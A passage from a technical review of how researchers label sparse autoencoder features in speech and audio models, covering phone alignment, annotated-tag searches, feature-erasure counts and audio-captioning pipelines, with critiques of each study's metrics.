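A more informative evaluation would need only a separate set of speakers as new data. Shuffling the labels among the labelled features and scoring them again would show how much of the 0.92 depends on the labels being right. Using only the most active labelled feature would give one prediction per frame, as in an ordinary classifier. The precision and recall of each feature, which the paper doesn't give for phones, would measure monosemanticity more directly than any accuracy for the whole dictionary.

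### Affricates and other classes in HuBERT

Using TIMIT avoids the aligner's errors. In *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Parra (2025) trained an SAE on the output of the last MLP in HuBERT-large, using about 762,000 frames from TIMIT's training recordings. The SAE expands each frame's 1,024 numbers to 4,096 features, and a penalty on total activation keeps about 3 per cent of them active. This version of HuBERT was fine-tuned on transcribed audiobooks, so its last layer had been trained to help produce text. Any match between features and phones there may be partly due to the audiobook transcripts.

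Parra looked in three ways for phonetic structure in the features whose activation varied most. The first was to plot when each of the top ten features exceeded its own 99th percentile. Several fired in bursts, which Parra took as a sign that they detect recurring patterns. But any feature exceeds its 99th percentile on about 1 per cent of frames, and neighbouring frames resemble one another, so bursts could appear without any connection to phones.

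Parra then clustered the frames by all their feature activations and compared the clusters with phonological categories. Four clusters had distinctly stronger associations with categories such as silence, vowels and stops (sounds like "p" and "t" that block the airflow completely). Because a cluster describes a combination of features, this result does not label any individual feature.

The most direct evidence is the average activation of individual features for each phonological class. Features 3233, 385, 2026 and 3623 were more selective for affricates (the "ch" and "j" sounds), and other features were more active on average for stops than for vowels. Features 1627, 3320 and 170 were active across all classes. Parra concluded that the features are partly monosemantic.

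A feature can have a much higher average activation on one class of sounds than on another and still have low precision for that class, especially if the class is rare. Suppose that affricates fill 1,000 frames of a test set and stops fill 15,000. A feature that is active on 60 per cent of the affricate frames and 10 per cent of the stop frames, at equal strength, has an average six times higher for affricates. But it is active on 600 affricate frames and 1,500 stop frames, so its precision for affricates is below 0.3. Parra reports neither precision nor recall, so the four affricate features could be anything from accurate detectors to features like this one.

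Parra describes the three features that are active in every class as polysemantic, but that doesn't follow either. A feature for a deep voice or loud speech would be active on vowels, stops and affricates and still have one meaning. Activity across all phones shows only that phone labels are unsuitable for describing the feature.

### Articulatory classes and labels without alignment

A list of phones can also fail to label features that do respond to speech sounds, such as Sadov's "p/b" feature in Whisper tiny. If its activity divides evenly between the two sounds, neither fills more than half of the active frames, so the majority rule gives no label. With a list of articulatory classes, the label "stop made with the lips" could have a precision near 1. Lift helps to identify classes that are too broad, because a feature that fires only on consonants has a lift of just 2 if half of all frames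 are consonants.

*Probing in the Wild* (2026) shows how to produce such labels without a transcript. The study used Allosaurus, a program that recognises phones directly from sound, on recordings of Mandarin sub-dialects, and assigned each phone to the nearest frame of the speech model wav2vec 2.0. A second program, PanPhon, converted each phone into 22 articulatory properties, marked present, absent or unspecified. The study used these labels to train classifiers on the model's full activation vectors, but they would also work for counting when a single SAE feature is active.

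Allosaurus's timing is less reliable. Its timestamps come from CTC, which trains a recogniser to output the right sequence of symbols but does little to make it place them precisely. McAuliffe and colleagues tested three aligners built on CTC speech recognisers and found mean word-boundary errors of 43 to 110 milliseconds on TIMIT, against about 20 for MFA. They did not test Allosaurus, but an error of 43 milliseconds would move a boundary by two frames, half the length of an 80-millisecond phone.

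Some recent studies of SAEs find speech-sound features without using alignments to test them. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) studied the text-to-speech system CosyVoice3 in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*. Google's Gemini model labelled the features that are active on speech from one-second clips, and some of the labels name phonemes. One second holds about eleven phones at TIMIT's average rate, so Gemini has to infer which of them the clips share. Each CosyVoice3 speech token also represents 40 milliseconds, which is too long to show exactly where a sound begins.

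To test the labels, Koriagin and colleagues had Gemini rate how well each one matched new examples from its own feature and from others. An example from the right feature scored higher than one from another feature about 65 per cent of the time for speech features and 92 per cent for text features, where guessing would give 50. The speech result covers all kinds of audio label, from laughter to accent, so it doesn't show how good the phoneme labels are. A forced alignment could show this, since the text of every utterance is known.

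*Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains an SAE together with classifiers for particular tasks and divides the active features into a linguistic group and a paralinguistic group, which covers properties of speech other than the words. Each active feature therefore comes with a coarse label. Knowing that a feature is in the linguistic group narrows down what it might respond to, but doesn't identify the specific sound.

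### Neighbouring sounds

Even perfect boundaries would leave some frames hard to classify, because speakers overlap neighbouring phones, which phoneticians call coarticulation. In "ham", air starts to flow through the nose before the lips close, so the end of the vowel already sounds nasal. A feature for nasal sound will be active on those last frames of the vowel, and those frames will count as errors. A hand-corrected transcript has the same problem as an aligner, because both label the nasal part of the vowel as vowel.

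*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports that in the large versions of HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and the related model WavLM, the vector for a frame also represents neighbouring phones, with a separate set of directions for each position. An SAE trained on such vectors could learn a feature for "the next phone is /m/". That feature would have one meaning, but it would be active during whatever sound comes before an /m/, so it could have low precision for every phone on the list.

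A researcher can look for these features by repeating the count with the labels of the previous and next phones. If precision for /m/ jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 when each frame is labelled with the next phone, the feature is mostly active during the phone before /m/. The search makes three comparisons instead of one, so some features will match by chance, and any match needs checking on new recordings.

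### Accents and reduced pronunciations

The dictionary used for alignment lists standard pronunciations, and speakers often depart from them. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) deals with African American English, in which "test" can lose its final /t/. The study had to add reduced forms of such words to MFA's dictionary and train a new acoustic model on its own recordings. Without the reduced form, the aligner must assign a time span to a /t/ that nobody said. A good /t/ feature stays inactive there, which lowers its measured recall. If the aligner labels the end of the /s/ as /t/, a good /s/ feature also loses measured precision.

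McAuliffe and colleagues have reduced this problem for some speakers. MFA's largest English model was trained on 3,500 hours of speech from about 72,000 people, and its dictionaries include American, British, Indian and Nigerian pronunciations. Optional rules add variants such as the tapped "t" of "butter". These rules lowered the mean boundary error on Buckeye from 13.8 to 12.9 milliseconds for a model trained on Buckeye, but raised the error on TIMIT.

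Accent can also affect what features represent. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from the encoder of Whisper large-v3, averaged over each recording. At layer 22 it distinguished New Zealand, Welsh, South African and Indian accents with 97 per cent accuracy. An SAE on that layer might have one feature for a vowel as New Zealanders pronounce it and another for the South African version. With a shared pronunciation dictionary, both would get the same phone label, and each would have low recall because it doesn't activate on the other group's speech. This split would not be visible in a test set with only one accent.

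### Sounds outside the inventory

Laughs, coughs and breaths can cause alignment errors, which can then lead to wrong feature labels. According to *Noise-Robust Forced Alignment for Spontaneous Speech* (2026), a standard aligner has to either learn to ignore a laugh or merge it into the neighbouring words. If it merges the laugh, a laughter feature would be labelled with whatever phones the aligner stretched across it. The paper's aligner adds units for "uh", "um" and twelve vocal events, including laughter, breaths, coughs and sighs. A researcher could use these units to score features for these sounds in the same way as features for phones.

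That aligner may share HuBERT's errors. It measures sound with the 22nd layer of WavLM, chosen because its activations correspond closely to phonemes, whereas older aligners use simple acoustic measurements. WavLM learned in much the same way as HuBERT. If both models confuse the same two sounds, the aligner may confuse them too, and a HuBERT feature would then match a wrong label. MFA's acoustic measurements produce cruder labels, but these depend less on the kind of model under study.

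Phone labels cannot describe other properties of speech, such as the speaker's voice. A feature for a particular voice is active on every phone the speaker says, roughly in proportion to how common each phone is, so its lift is close to 1 for every phone. This flat profile distinguishes features unrelated to phones from those that respond to two or three of them.

Features for the edges of speech are easier to mislabel. Aparin and colleagues found two in the eleventh layer of HuBERT, feature 3249 for the beginning of speech and feature 3081 for the end. Many of the frames around such an edge are silent. If silence counts as a label and fills more than half of a feature's active frames, the majority rule will label the feature "silence", although it is inactive through most of the silence in a recording. High precision with very low recall would suggest that the label is wrong, but the alignment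 can't provide the right one. Aparin and colleagues instead identified the two features by averaging the spectrograms around the frames where each was most active.

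## Labelling features with annotated recordings and acoustic measurements

Researchers use annotated recordings to study laughter, accents and other properties that a list of phones leaves out. They can look for a single feature that matches a tag. They can also start from a concept and count how many features a classifier needs to recognise it, or how many they must delete before the classifier fails. The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same SAE.

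### Searching for a feature that matches a tag

Aparin and colleagues searched for such features in a reference set of 1,000 clips of speech and everyday sounds. For each tag, they took every feature that was active on the tagged clips and used it as a yes-or-no detector, trying activation thresholds from the feature's lowest value to its highest in steps of 0.1. They counted a feature as matching the tag if its F1 exceeded 0.5 at any threshold.

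This search found whispering features in layers 1 to 5 of HuBERT, including the one in layer 4 with an F1 of 0.6. It found laughter features in layers 1 to 6 of HuBERT and in layers 1, 6 and 9 of Whisper, and features for sighs and sneezes in the first seven layers of both models. It found no reliable feature for animal sounds or breathing. Aparin and colleagues took this as a sign that the models spread these concepts over many features.

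The search picks the best of thousands of features and many thresholds on the same clips it uses for scoring, so some of the chosen features would do worse on new recordings, especially for rare tags. For a common tag like "speech", even a feature that is active on every clip could count as a match. If a tag applies to a share $p$ of the clips, such a feature has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which reaches 0.5 when $p$ is one third.

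The failures don't show that the concepts are spread out either. "Animal sounds" covers barking, birdsong and insects, and an SAE might have a good feature for each. If a fifth of the animal clips contained barking, a perfect bark feature would have a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of only 0.33 for the whole category. The annotations may explain the difficulty with breathing. Speakers breathe between phrases, so a good breathing feature would also be active on many clips tagged only as speech, and each of those would count as an error.

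### How a Spanish feature split in two

Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, observed a concept splitting between features in this way. They studied TitaNet, a model that converts a few seconds of speech into a vector of 192 numbers characterising the speaker. They trained SAEs with 100 to 1,200 features on about 1.1 million of these vectors, taken from customer-support calls.

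They first tried to label each feature by listening to clips that activated it, but most features corresponded to nothing obvious in the audio. They then annotated clips for language and hold music and trained a logistic regression classifier, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of the features. The weights showed which feature mattered most for each label. In an SAE with 200 features, feature 15 detected Spanish with a precision of 99.2 per cent and a recall of 95.5 per cent. Feature 74 detected hold music with a precision of 92.3 per cent and a recall of 99.1 per cent.

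In SAEs with about 300 or more features, the Spanish feature split into one for men and one for women. The recall of the best single feature fell to about 70 per cent, which is also the share of women among the Spanish test clips (279 of 400). A feature that fired on every clip of a Spanish-speaking man and on no others would have a recall of about 30 per cent for Spanish and an F1 of 0.46. Aparin and colleagues would reject it as a Spanish feature under their rule, although its meaning is clear.

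The original feature's errors suggest that "Spanish" may not be quite the right label. Pluth and colleagues report that 91 per cent of the false positives seemed to be native Spanish speakers speaking English. That percentage must come from a larger set of clips, because the test results imply only about three false positives. If the percentage is right, the feature may respond to a Spanish accent, which would make sense in a model trained to tell speakers apart. None of the SAEs had a feature for English, the language of most of the training calls. Pluth and colleagues think the SAEs treat English as the default and only use features to mark departures from it.

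### The choice of comparison recordings

A feature that matches a tag can be responding to something else if the tagged clips differ from the others in more than one way. Koriagin and colleagues tested whether one feature of the text-to-speech system CosyVoice3 could separate laughter, four emotions and eleven accents from neutral speech. They trained a classifier on all 16,384 SAE features, kept the feature with the largest average weight and retrained the classifier on that feature alone. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random clip with the concept higher than a random neutral one, so guessing gives 0.5. At the best layer for each concept, the average ROC-AUC was about 0.93 each for laughter, emotion and accent.

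Koriagin and colleagues call this a monosemanticity test, but it tests only whether one feature distinguishes two sets of recordings. The neutral clips all come from one collection, while the laughs, emotions and accents come from three others. A feature that responds to the sound of the microphone or room in the accent collection could therefore separate all eleven accents from the neutral clips. The Welsh and New Zealand accents have only one speaker each, as the paper acknowledges, so a feature that responds to that person's voice would also separate the accent from the neutral clips. A feature that responds to both laughter and barking could get a perfect score, because the test contains no barking.

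The test can also miss good features because it uses activations from only the last speech token in the recording. At layer 20, the selected laughter feature reached only 0.70. Yet Koriagin and colleagues raised the measured probability of laughter from 0.02 to 0.79 by turning up a different feature at that layer, feature 14834. A laughter feature may have stopped activating by the last token.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) ranks features by how selectively they respond to an emotion. The top six for anger were active in angry speech and inactive in matched neutral speech. Matching makes it less likely that recording conditions explain the difference, but the features could still be responding to loud speech in general. Testing this would require recordings of people speaking loudly for other reasons, such as shouting with joy or calling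 across a street.

### Counting the features behind an accent or emotion

To count the features behind a concept, Aparin and colleagues first ranked all 6,144 by how well each separates the classes. They used the Fisher score, which for two classes is commonly written as

$$F_j = \frac{(\mu_{j,1} - \mu_{j,2})^2}{\sigma_{j,1}^2 + \sigma_{j,2}^2}$$

Here $\mu_{j,1}$ and $\mu_{j,2}$ are the averages of feature $j$ in the two classes, and $\sigma_{j,1}^2$ and $\sigma_{j,2}^2$ are its variances. The score is high when the averages are far apart and the feature varies little within each class.

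Top-k probing keeps the $k$ highest-ranked features, sets the others to zero and uses the SAE's decoder to convert the result into an activation vector. A classifier is then trained for the task on these vectors. If it does nearly as well with $k = 50$ as with the whole dictionary, 50 features contain most of the relevant information. Erasure instead sets the top $k$ features to zero and trains a classifier on what remains. It repeats this with larger $k$, training a new classifier each time, until the classifier performs no better than chance.

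About 10 to 150 features were enough to tell male from female voices, or clean from noisy speech. Recognising five accents or five emotions took 500 to 3,000. Removing the information completely took about 2,000 features, a third of the dictionary.

Aparin and colleagues attribute the high numbers to the many cues that make up a trait like accent, including individual speech sounds, rhythm and intonation. If so, each feature could still have one meaning. A feature for the tapped "t" in "butter" would help identify American speakers because they use that sound more often than British speakers, but its correct label would still be "tapped t". Features for individual voices could also raise the count. If the same speakers appear in the training and test recordings, a classifier can infer the accent by recognising the person. The paper doesn't report using different speakers for the two sets.

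### Erasing the letter "A"

Aparin and colleagues tried to erase the spoken letter "A" from the SAE features for HuBERT's last layer, using AVLetters2, a collection in which five speakers say the letters of the alphabet. Nearly erasing it took the 1,152 removals mentioned earlier, or 19 per cent of the dictionary, even though a vowel should be simpler than an accent. They retrained the classifier after each removal, and it continued to recognise the other vowels well until more than 27 per cent of the features were gone.

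The paper's abstract says that erasing a concept requires "removal of only 19-27% of features". In the experiment, removing 19 per cent of features nearly erased "A", and removals could reach 27 per cent before they damaged the other vowels. This gap of about 500 features is the evidence that the SAE separates "A" from other vowels to some degree. The abstract's range also excludes the roughly 2,000 features in the tests on whole recordings. The word "only" is generous, since Aparin and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that tens of features can be enough in language models.

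The name of the letter "A" is a diphthong that glides towards "ee", and the name of "I" ends in a similar glide, so some features that help to identify "A" probably respond to a part of its sound that other letters share.

### Why the classifier changes the count

The figure of 1,152 depends on the type of classifier. With the standard settings of the same software, Aparin and colleagues needed to remove only 160 to 400 features. These settings add regularisation, a penalty on large weights, so that training minimises

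$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot f_i}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

where $f_i$ contains the feature values for clip $i$, $w$ contains the weights, and $y_i$ is 1 for an "A" and −1 for another vowel. The first term measures how badly the classifier fits the clips, and the second is the penalty.

Suppose the strong features are gone and one remaining feature is, on average, 0.01 higher for "A" than for other vowels. To separate the classes by 5 in the weighted sum, that feature needs a weight of 500, which adds 125,000 to the penalty. Guessing gives a loss of only about 0.69 per clip. The regularised classifier therefore reaches a lower total loss by ignoring the feature, and "A" seems to have been erased even though the feature still carries information about it. Without the penalty, a classifier can use differences of any size.

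This is why Aparin and colleagues prefer the result without regularisation. But that version has more features than training clips, so the classifier can often fit the training clips perfectly by using accidental differences between them. They report that training became unstable. A classifier that relies on these differences may fail on the test clips while usable information remains, so even the count of 1,152 may be too low. A larger collection of speakers would give a more reliable count.

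### Why one feature can be enough to recognise a vowel

When Aparin and colleagues added features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, one or two were enough to distinguish a vowel from the others. The same was true of individual coordinates of HuBERT's original activation vectors. This is compatible with the 1,152 removals because the two tests measure different things. If 500 features were each active on "A" and no other vowel, any one would be enough to recognise it, and deleting 499 would still leave one that worked.

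Few of the features involved are duplicates. Aparin and colleagues counted two features as duplicates if they were active together on more than half of the frames where either was active. In HuBERT's last layer, only 219 of the 6,144 features had a duplicate on audiobook speech. Different features may respond to different stages of the vowel, different voices or different neighbouring sounds.

Neither number measures monosemanticity. Recognising "A" among a few vowels from five speakers is easy, and a feature that also responded to violins would still pass this test. A high removal count could come from many specific features or from many features that each respond to a mixture of sounds. A researcher would have to examine individual features on a wide range of recordings to tell these cases apart.

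Features that training has set aside for one concept can still contain information about another. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* divided an SAE for the speech encoder SPEAR into 4,096 features for phones and 1,024 for speaker, emotion and prosody. A classifier could still identify which of 251 people was speaking from the phone features alone, with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 6.2 per cent only when training also penalised speaker information in the phone features. On podcasts with 700 speakers, a new classifier using this SAE identified the speaker 12.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.14 per cent for guessing.

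### Differences between encoders and layers

The number of features a label needs also depends on how the underlying model was trained. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (2026), Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues trained SAEs on seven audio encoders and compared how the encoders represent the evidence for a label. The evidence was concentrated in about eight features on average in CLAP-HTSAT, but spread over broader sets of more polysemantic features in the speech encoders. A likely reason is that CLAP was trained to place recordings close to their text descriptions in one vector space. This rewards grouping sounds that people describe in the same words, while a speech encoder's training does not reward a compact representation of "dog bark".

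Batra and colleagues also found that a feature's label may not hold in poor acoustic conditions. When they degraded the recordings, the overall direction of a small Whisper model's activation vectors changed little, but the SAE features that its classifier relied on stopped firing. As a result, its score fell more than that of any other encoder in the study. A feature with good precision and recall on clean clips may therefore fail to detect the same sound in a noisy street.

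Results also depend on which layer is used. *Listening at the Right Layer*, which compares encoders trained in many different ways, finds that using the final layer lowers the task score by at least 10 points in about half of the combinations of encoder and task. Aparin and colleagues found most of their features for whispering, laughter and sneezing in the first half of the network, so someone who searched only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the model has no such features.

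### Which features are active, and how strongly

Precision and recall depend only on whether a feature's activation is above a threshold, but the strength of the activation may also carry information. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined this for accents in audio codecs, which are models that compress sound. They averaged each recording into one vector, encoded it with an SAE and trained classifiers to distinguish American from British speakers. One classifier received only the list of active features, while another received only the activation strengths, sorted from highest to lowest, with no indication of which features they belonged to.

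| Codec | F1 points lost with the active features only | F1 points lost with the sorted strengths only |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechTokenizer | about 7 | 24 to 29 |
| DAC | 10 to 12 | 3 to 5 |

These losses are for the sparsest setting and are relative to a classifier that uses the codec's original vector. SpeechTokenizer was trained partly to imitate HuBERT, and Wang and colleagues conclude that codecs of this type represent accent mainly by which features are active. They conclude that DAC, which has no such phonetic training, represents accent mainly by how strongly features are active.

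For DAC, sound quality could also explain the result. A sorted list of strengths doesn't show which feature each strength belongs to, so the classifier must be using some overall property of the recording. That property could be sound quality if the American and British speakers are unevenly divided among the 11 collections the recordings come from. In either case, an SAE can preserve almost all the information about accent without having any feature that can accurately be labelled "British".

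### Averaged spectrograms

Some labels need no annotations, because a program can measure the relevant property directly from the sound. To identify the two speech-boundary features in HuBERT's eleventh layer, Aparin and colleagues averaged one-second spectrograms centred on each feature's strongest frames. Averaging preserves the patterns the spectrograms share and blurs the rest. In the averaged spectrograms, the energy lies to the right of the centre for the onset feature, which fires as sound begins, and to the left for the offset feature.

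The paper's main text describes these features as marking boundaries of speech, but its appendix describes a search for the beginnings and ends of words. These boundaries can differ because speakers often leave no silence between words. A forced alignment could show which description fits by revealing whether the features also fire at word boundaries in the middle of a phrase.

Averaging the windows can also hide a feature's second meaning. If the feature responds to both a rising whistle and a falling one, the two slopes combine into a cross that matches neither sound. Sorting the windows into groups before averaging would reveal both whistles.

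### Maps from features to pitch, loudness and timbre

Paek and colleagues measured three properties in about 31 hours of music and divided the values of each into bins. They trained a linear classifier to predict the bin from SAE features, which were extracted from the internal representations of three audio compressors: EnCodec, WavTokenizer and the one that the music generator DiffRhythm uses.

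| Property | Measurement | Bins | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | estimated note | 66 | 0.75 to 0.87 |
| Loudness | average signal energy | 20 | 0.56 to 0.63 for EnCodec, 0.17 to 0.49 for the others |
| Timbre | spectral centroid, the average frequency weighted by strength | 20 | 0.17 to 0.46 |

The classifier is linear, so feature $j$ contributes $W_{kj} f_j$ to bin $k$, the weight times the activation. A single peak among a feature's 66 pitch weights would suggest that the feature represents one note, and peaks an octave apart would suggest that it represents the same note in every octave, such as every C.

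But the accuracies describe the whole map, and Paek and colleagues don't report how many features have such a clean profile. The weights can also be misleading, because the classifier may give all the weight to one of two features that carry the same information. The accuracies are also hard to compare across properties. A prediction that is one bin too loud counts as completely wrong, although a listener might not notice the difference, and about a quarter of the audio is drumming, which often has no clear pitch to predict.

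### Singing voices and the completeness score

In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, Mariotte, Lebourdais and colleagues (2025) measured how many features it takes to predict a property. They trained SAEs with 2,048 features on four models, including HuBERT and its relative WavLM, using ten hours of singing by 20 professionals. They averaged over time to get one vector per recording, then fitted a linear regression from the features to each of 88 standard voice measurements, such as pitch, loudness and formants (the resonances that distinguish vowels).

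They recorded how accurate each prediction was and how few features it used. They call the second measure completeness. In its usual form, it is

$$C = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \log_N p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the total weight on feature $j$ and $N$ is the number of features. The score is 1 if a single feature has all the weight and 0 if all features share it equally. Equal weight on 20 of 2,048 features gives 0.61.

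The SAE features predicted the measurements about as well as the original vectors did, with higher completeness. Mariotte and colleagues expected the higher completeness, because fewer active features have to carry the same information. The greater length of the SAE's vector may also contribute, since this formula gives a higher score when the same number of equally weighted coordinates belongs to a longer vector. Equal weight on 20 of the original 768 coordinates gives only 0.55.

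Completeness also differs from monosemanticity. If one feature alone predicted both pitch and loudness, both would have a completeness of 1, even though the feature would have two meanings. The scoring scheme that Mariotte and colleagues follow has a separate measure for this, but they do not report it. Their clearest result is that early layers of HuBERT and WavLM gave the best predictions of pitch, while the last layer gave the best predictions of formants.

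### Features for continuous properties

Pitch, loudness and speaking rate vary continuously, and Pluth and colleagues could not tell how their SAEs represented such properties. An SAE might use several features that each cover part of the range, which is the assumption behind the bins for musical notes, or a single feature that becomes stronger as the property increases. In CosyVoice3, a single feature can at least control how long the model's speech lasts. Koriagin and colleagues shortened the voiced part of the speech from 3.96 seconds to 2.75 by turning feature 3024 up, and lengthened it to 10.57 seconds by turning the feature down.

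A feature of this kind is active across the whole range, so it would have low precision for every bin and a tag search would reject it. A better test is to plot its average activation against the measured property in new recordings. A steady rise would support a label like "speaking rate" if it remained with loudness, pitch and speaker held constant.

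## Labelling features with audio captioning models

Captioning models can name features for sounds that nobody has tagged, and they save a great deal of listening. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) estimate that labelling one of their larger SAEs by ear would take about 18 hours. They count only the time needed to play ten ten-second clips for each usable feature, and they assume that just 1 per cent of the SAE's 65,536 features are usable.

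To label a feature, a researcher chooses clips for it, cuts them, has an audio captioning model describe them and reduces the descriptions to one label. A mistake at any step can cause an error in the label.

### Four pipelines

Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) built the first of these pipelines, Audio Network Dissection (*AND*), to label neurons rather than SAE features. They applied it to three sound classifiers, AST and two versions of BEATs. AST learned from labelled sounds, while BEATs learns from unlabelled audio before it is trained to classify. The clips came from ESC-50, the collection of environmental sounds that Sadov also used.

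The captioning model SALMONN-13B described every clip in the collection, which took about 40 hours on one graphics processor. For each neuron, the language model Llama-2-chat-13B summarised what the captions of the five clips with the highest activation had in common, then did the same for the five clips with the lowest activation. A calibration step deleted any point in the first summary that closely resembled a point in the second. For example, if both summaries mentioned an absence of background noise, this step removed that point from the neuron's label.

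Three later pipelines label SAE features. Singh and colleagues worked on the music generation model MusicGen, Aparin and colleagues on Whisper and HuBERT, and Faisal and colleagues on Qwen2-Audio.

| Study | Clips chosen for a feature | What the describing model receives | Describing model | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | five with the highest activation, five with the lowest | whole clips, one at a time | SALMONN-13B | Llama-2-chat-13B |
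| Singh and colleagues | ten with the highest mean activation | all ten joined into one recording | Gemini Flash 1.5 | none, as Gemini labels the set directly |
| Aparin and colleagues | active frames from top-activating clips | two-second chunks made of active frames | a captioner that Xu and colleagues published in 2024 | GPT-4o mini |
| Faisal and colleagues | four with the highest mean activation times coverage | whole clips, one at a time | SeaLLM-Audio-7B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |

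### Choosing the clips

A feature has a separate activation for every frame or token, so ranking the clips requires a single number for each. Singh and colleagues use the mean activation over the clip. Faisal and colleagues multiply the mean by coverage, the share of the clip's tokens on which the feature is active:

$$r = \mu \cdot c, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t, \qquad c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[z_t > 0]$$

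Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the clip and $z_t$ is the feature's activation on token $t$. The mean includes inactive tokens as zeros, so it equals $\bar{a}\,c$, where $\bar{a}$ is the average over active tokens only. The clip score is therefore $\bar{a}\,c^2$, which includes coverage twice.

Suppose a feature responds strongly to a bark in one clip and weakly to a hum in another, and each clip has 100 tokens:

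| Clip | Active tokens | Activation when active | Mean activation | Coverage | Clip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short bark | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Steady hum | 80 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The bark has the highest mean activation, but the hum has a much higher clip score. If hums fill all four places, the label will describe the hum and omit the bark, even though the feature responds most strongly to the bark.

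Still, favouring coverage makes sense when the captioner receives whole clips. If a bark takes up a tenth of a street recording, the caption may mostly describe traffic. When coverage is favoured, a feature that responds only to barks scores highest on clips full of barking, which a captioner is more likely to describe as barking.

Faisal and colleagues compared the selection rules by how well the resulting feature names matched the sound tags in FSD50K. These are the results for layer 26 of Qwen2-Audio:

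| How the four clips are chosen | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| By mean activation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| By coverage | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| By mean activation times coverage | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The combined rule raises F1 by a third over coverage alone. Some of the gain may come from naming different features, because the pipeline chooses which features to name by their monosemanticity scores, and those scores depend on which clips the rule selects.

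Before labelling features, Singh and colleagues discard those active on fewer than 1 per cent of the music tracks, which have too few examples, and those active on more than 25 per cent, which they consider too diffuse. This leaves 4,697 features from 40 SAEs, and half of these features come from a single SAE on an early layer. The upper limit could remove a good feature for drums, since drums occur in a large share of recorded music.

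### What the captioner receives

Aparin and colleagues take the recordings with a feature's highest activations and keep only the frames where its activation exceeds 0.1, a threshold they chose by trial. They then join these frames end to end and cut the result into two-second chunks.

A chunk contains 100 frames. If a feature is active throughout a siren, the chunk may be a continuous stretch of the original recording. If the feature is active for only five frames of a vowel, the chunk consists of about 20 fragments from different words and often different people. The method removes sounds that occur only while the feature is inactive, but it also removes the rest of the word, the pauses and the rhythm, and it adds abrupt joins between fragments.

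This causes one of the failures that Aparin and colleagues describe. For a feature that responds to the vowel "A", the chunks consist of various people producing the isolated sound, and the captioner may describe them as a conversation between several speakers. The mistake is understandable because the pipeline joins the fragments so that several voices follow one another, which creates an apparent conversation.

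Whole clips have the opposite problem. The pipelines of Wu and colleagues and of Faisal and colleagues give the captioner no information about when the feature was active. A feature for car horns might have four street scenes as its top clips, and all four captions might mostly describe the traffic. Using several clips corrects this only if the irrelevant sounds differ between them.

The one-second clips that Koriagin and colleagues gave Gemini fall between these extremes. The active moment is near the middle of each clip, and Gemini also receives contrast clips from unrelated features and activation values scaled to the feature's peak. If the contrast clips also contain speech, "a person is speaking" doesn't distinguish the feature, which encourages Gemini to give a more specific label.

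None of the four pipelines compares different ways of cutting the audio while keeping the captioner the same. A simple way to do this would be to label the same features from spliced frames, one-second windows and whole clips, then test each feature's three labels on new recordings.

### What the captioner can describe

The AudioSAE pipeline found features for "ringing alarms", "high-pitched beeping", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing". Aparin and colleagues say these labels were absent from the dataset annotations. ESC-50, one of the collections behind their reference set, has classes for clock alarms and chirping birds, so they probably mean the tags used in their own search, not every annotation in the original collections. The labels are useful either way, because nobody had to decide in advance which sounds to look for.

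Alarms, birds and guitars are also the kinds of sound this captioner was trained to describe. Its training data was mostly music and environmental sound, so it had little training in describing individual speech sounds. Aparin and colleagues blame this for the "ba" feature's label, "a man is speaking". Cutting the audio better might not help, since a captioner with the same training could describe a clean recording of someone repeating "ba" the same way.

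The pipeline's test data was largely speech. Aparin and colleagues warn that small but frequent activations on speech can pull a label towards speech and hide rarer musical or environmental sounds. Speech labels are the most common for both Whisper and HuBERT, but this partly reflects the test data, so it can't be taken as an estimate of how many features respond to speech.

Some summaries in *AND* contain another kind of irrelevant detail, such as that the recordings are in mono or of high quality, or that they could serve as sound effects in films and video games. SALMONN may have learned to make these remarks from the descriptions in sound-effects libraries, which are similar. The remarks describe the recording or its possible uses and give almost no information about the neuron.

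Classifiers with a fixed list of tags avoid such remarks. Singh and colleagues tested the music classifiers in the Essentia library as an alternative to Gemini. Essentia's tags were closer than Gemini's to the clips in CLAP's shared embedding space for audio and text. Listeners who chose the best label for a feature also reported more confidence with Essentia's tags (3.96 out of 5) than with Gemini's (3.19).

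But a fixed list of labels can't name everything the SAEs found. Singh and colleagues listened to some features themselves and gave them labels such as "Single Instrument, Single Note" and "Oscillating Bell-like Timbres". One feature responded to pop-ballad piano that sounded programmed, with rigid timing and little variation in loudness. A classifier for genre, mood and instrument might label this feature "piano" and miss the qualities that set it apart.

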